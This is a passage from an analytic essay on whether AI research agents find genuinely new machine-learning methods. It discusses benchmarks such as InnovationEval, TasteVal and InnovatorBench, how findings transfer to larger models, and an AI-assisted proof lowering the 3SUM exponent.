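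The budget doesn't fully explain why the agents in InnovationEval found nothing comparable to SDPO, since they could divide their 3,000 GPU-hours as they liked. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tests agents on whole projects from the first idea to the written paper, concludes that compute is not the bottleneck. Fable 5.1 dropped SDPO after a few bad results, which shows that an agent can reject a good idea too early even when it has plenty of compute left.

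### Trying the winners on larger models

There is a little evidence that changes that do well in short tests still help at larger scale. Karpathy applied the 20 or so changes found on the 12-layer model to one with 24 layers, and gu-log reports that the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. So the changes can't all have been luck. But doubling the layers is a small step compared with the difference between nanochat and a leading laboratory's models.

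Safdar and Saadeldin's agent was less successful. Several of its earlier findings reversed when it moved from a network with 5.8 million weights to one with 22 million. Blending pairs of training images had lowered accuracy by 0.68 percentage points in the small network but raised it by 0.77 in the larger one. The agent carried over its old settings without checking them and needed several experiments to correct them. The larger network was also trained on a harder set of images, so its size may not have caused the reversals.

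Both cases concern changes that an agent tested and then carried over. Finding out which useful changes are lost in short tests would require retesting the rejected ones. Retesting all 680 or so of autoresearch's rejected changes on a larger model would take a lot of compute, but a random sample of 30 would show whether rejected changes often improve the larger model.

A longer time budget can also help. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, 2026) found that agents needed more than 11 hours to reach their best results, and were impatient and managed their resources badly. The models tested included GPT-5 and Claude 4, which are now more than a year old.

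### Better models, few tests

Results from early or mid-2026 may already understate what agents can do. Owen and Bye call progress exceptionally fast and say recent models score far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports that AI outperformed human experts at choosing experiments and interpreting them. The test covers eight unpublished problems, with up to 40 H100-hours per attempt. A separate agent writes all the code, so programming skill doesn't count. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less compute than the best human expert to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. If that ratio held for larger projects, Claude could achieve with 3,000 GPU-hours what the expert would need 6,900 to achieve.

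The models' advantage in compute saved has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their advantage in final score has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. The two rates can differ because even a slightly better score can take a lot more compute late in a run. TasteVal also supplies the problem, so it doesn't test whether a model would choose a new direction itself.

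Laboratories report larger gains from their own work. Anthropic staff, for example, informally describe a roughly twelvefold increase in research labour. METR warns that reports of AI's contributions to AI research favour successes, which makes them hard to generalise from. A gain in labour also does not show whether the extra work produced new methods or refined old ones.

The public evidence is thin as well. InnovationEval has so far targeted only one paper, and only seven of the 36 tasks in Li's study were about developing models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that tests with narrow, checkable tasks leave out open-ended research, which is where one would look for a new paradigm.

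### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

In mathematics and the theory of algorithms, AI produced major results in 2026. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The obvious methods take about n² steps, and computer scientists had long assumed that nobody could lower the exponent of 2. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof that lowers it to 1.9992. The same paper lowers the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it.

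An experiment would probably have missed this discovery. For a list of a million numbers, the ratio between the old and new step counts is

1,000,000^(2 − 1.9992) ≈ 1.01

so the new method saves about 1% of the steps, and any extra work within each step could easily wipe that out. An agent that timed both programs for five minutes and kept the faster one would very likely have thrown the new one away. The proof settles the matter for lists of every length, and checking it takes very little computing. No comparable proof can tell a laboratory that a new kind of network will work better with 1,000 times the compute.

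The contrast suggests that slow, costly and noisy experiments are one reason AI systems keep refining old methods in machine learning. If experiments are the limiting step, AI should make its boldest discoveries in fields that don't need them, and so far it roughly has.

But the two fields differ in other ways. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) lists several reasons why AI may appear to speed up discovery more in some fields than in others. Models may be better at some kinds of problem, or developers may have spent more on training them for those fields. Models are also easier to train in fields where answers are easy to check, so their mathematical skill could come from their training, even if experiments do not hold back machine-learning research today. Companies may keep their best algorithms secret, but they have good reason to announce a proof of a famous theorem. Some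 fields keep better records of discoveries than others.

The comparison is also uneven. The 3SUM proof came from an unreleased model and was selected because it was a remarkable success, while the agent studies used public models and counted every failure. A cleaner test would stay within machine learning and vary only how long it takes to check an idea. Researchers could give the same agents the same problem with runs of five minutes, one hour or one day, keep the number of runs equal, and count how many of the surviving ideas were new.
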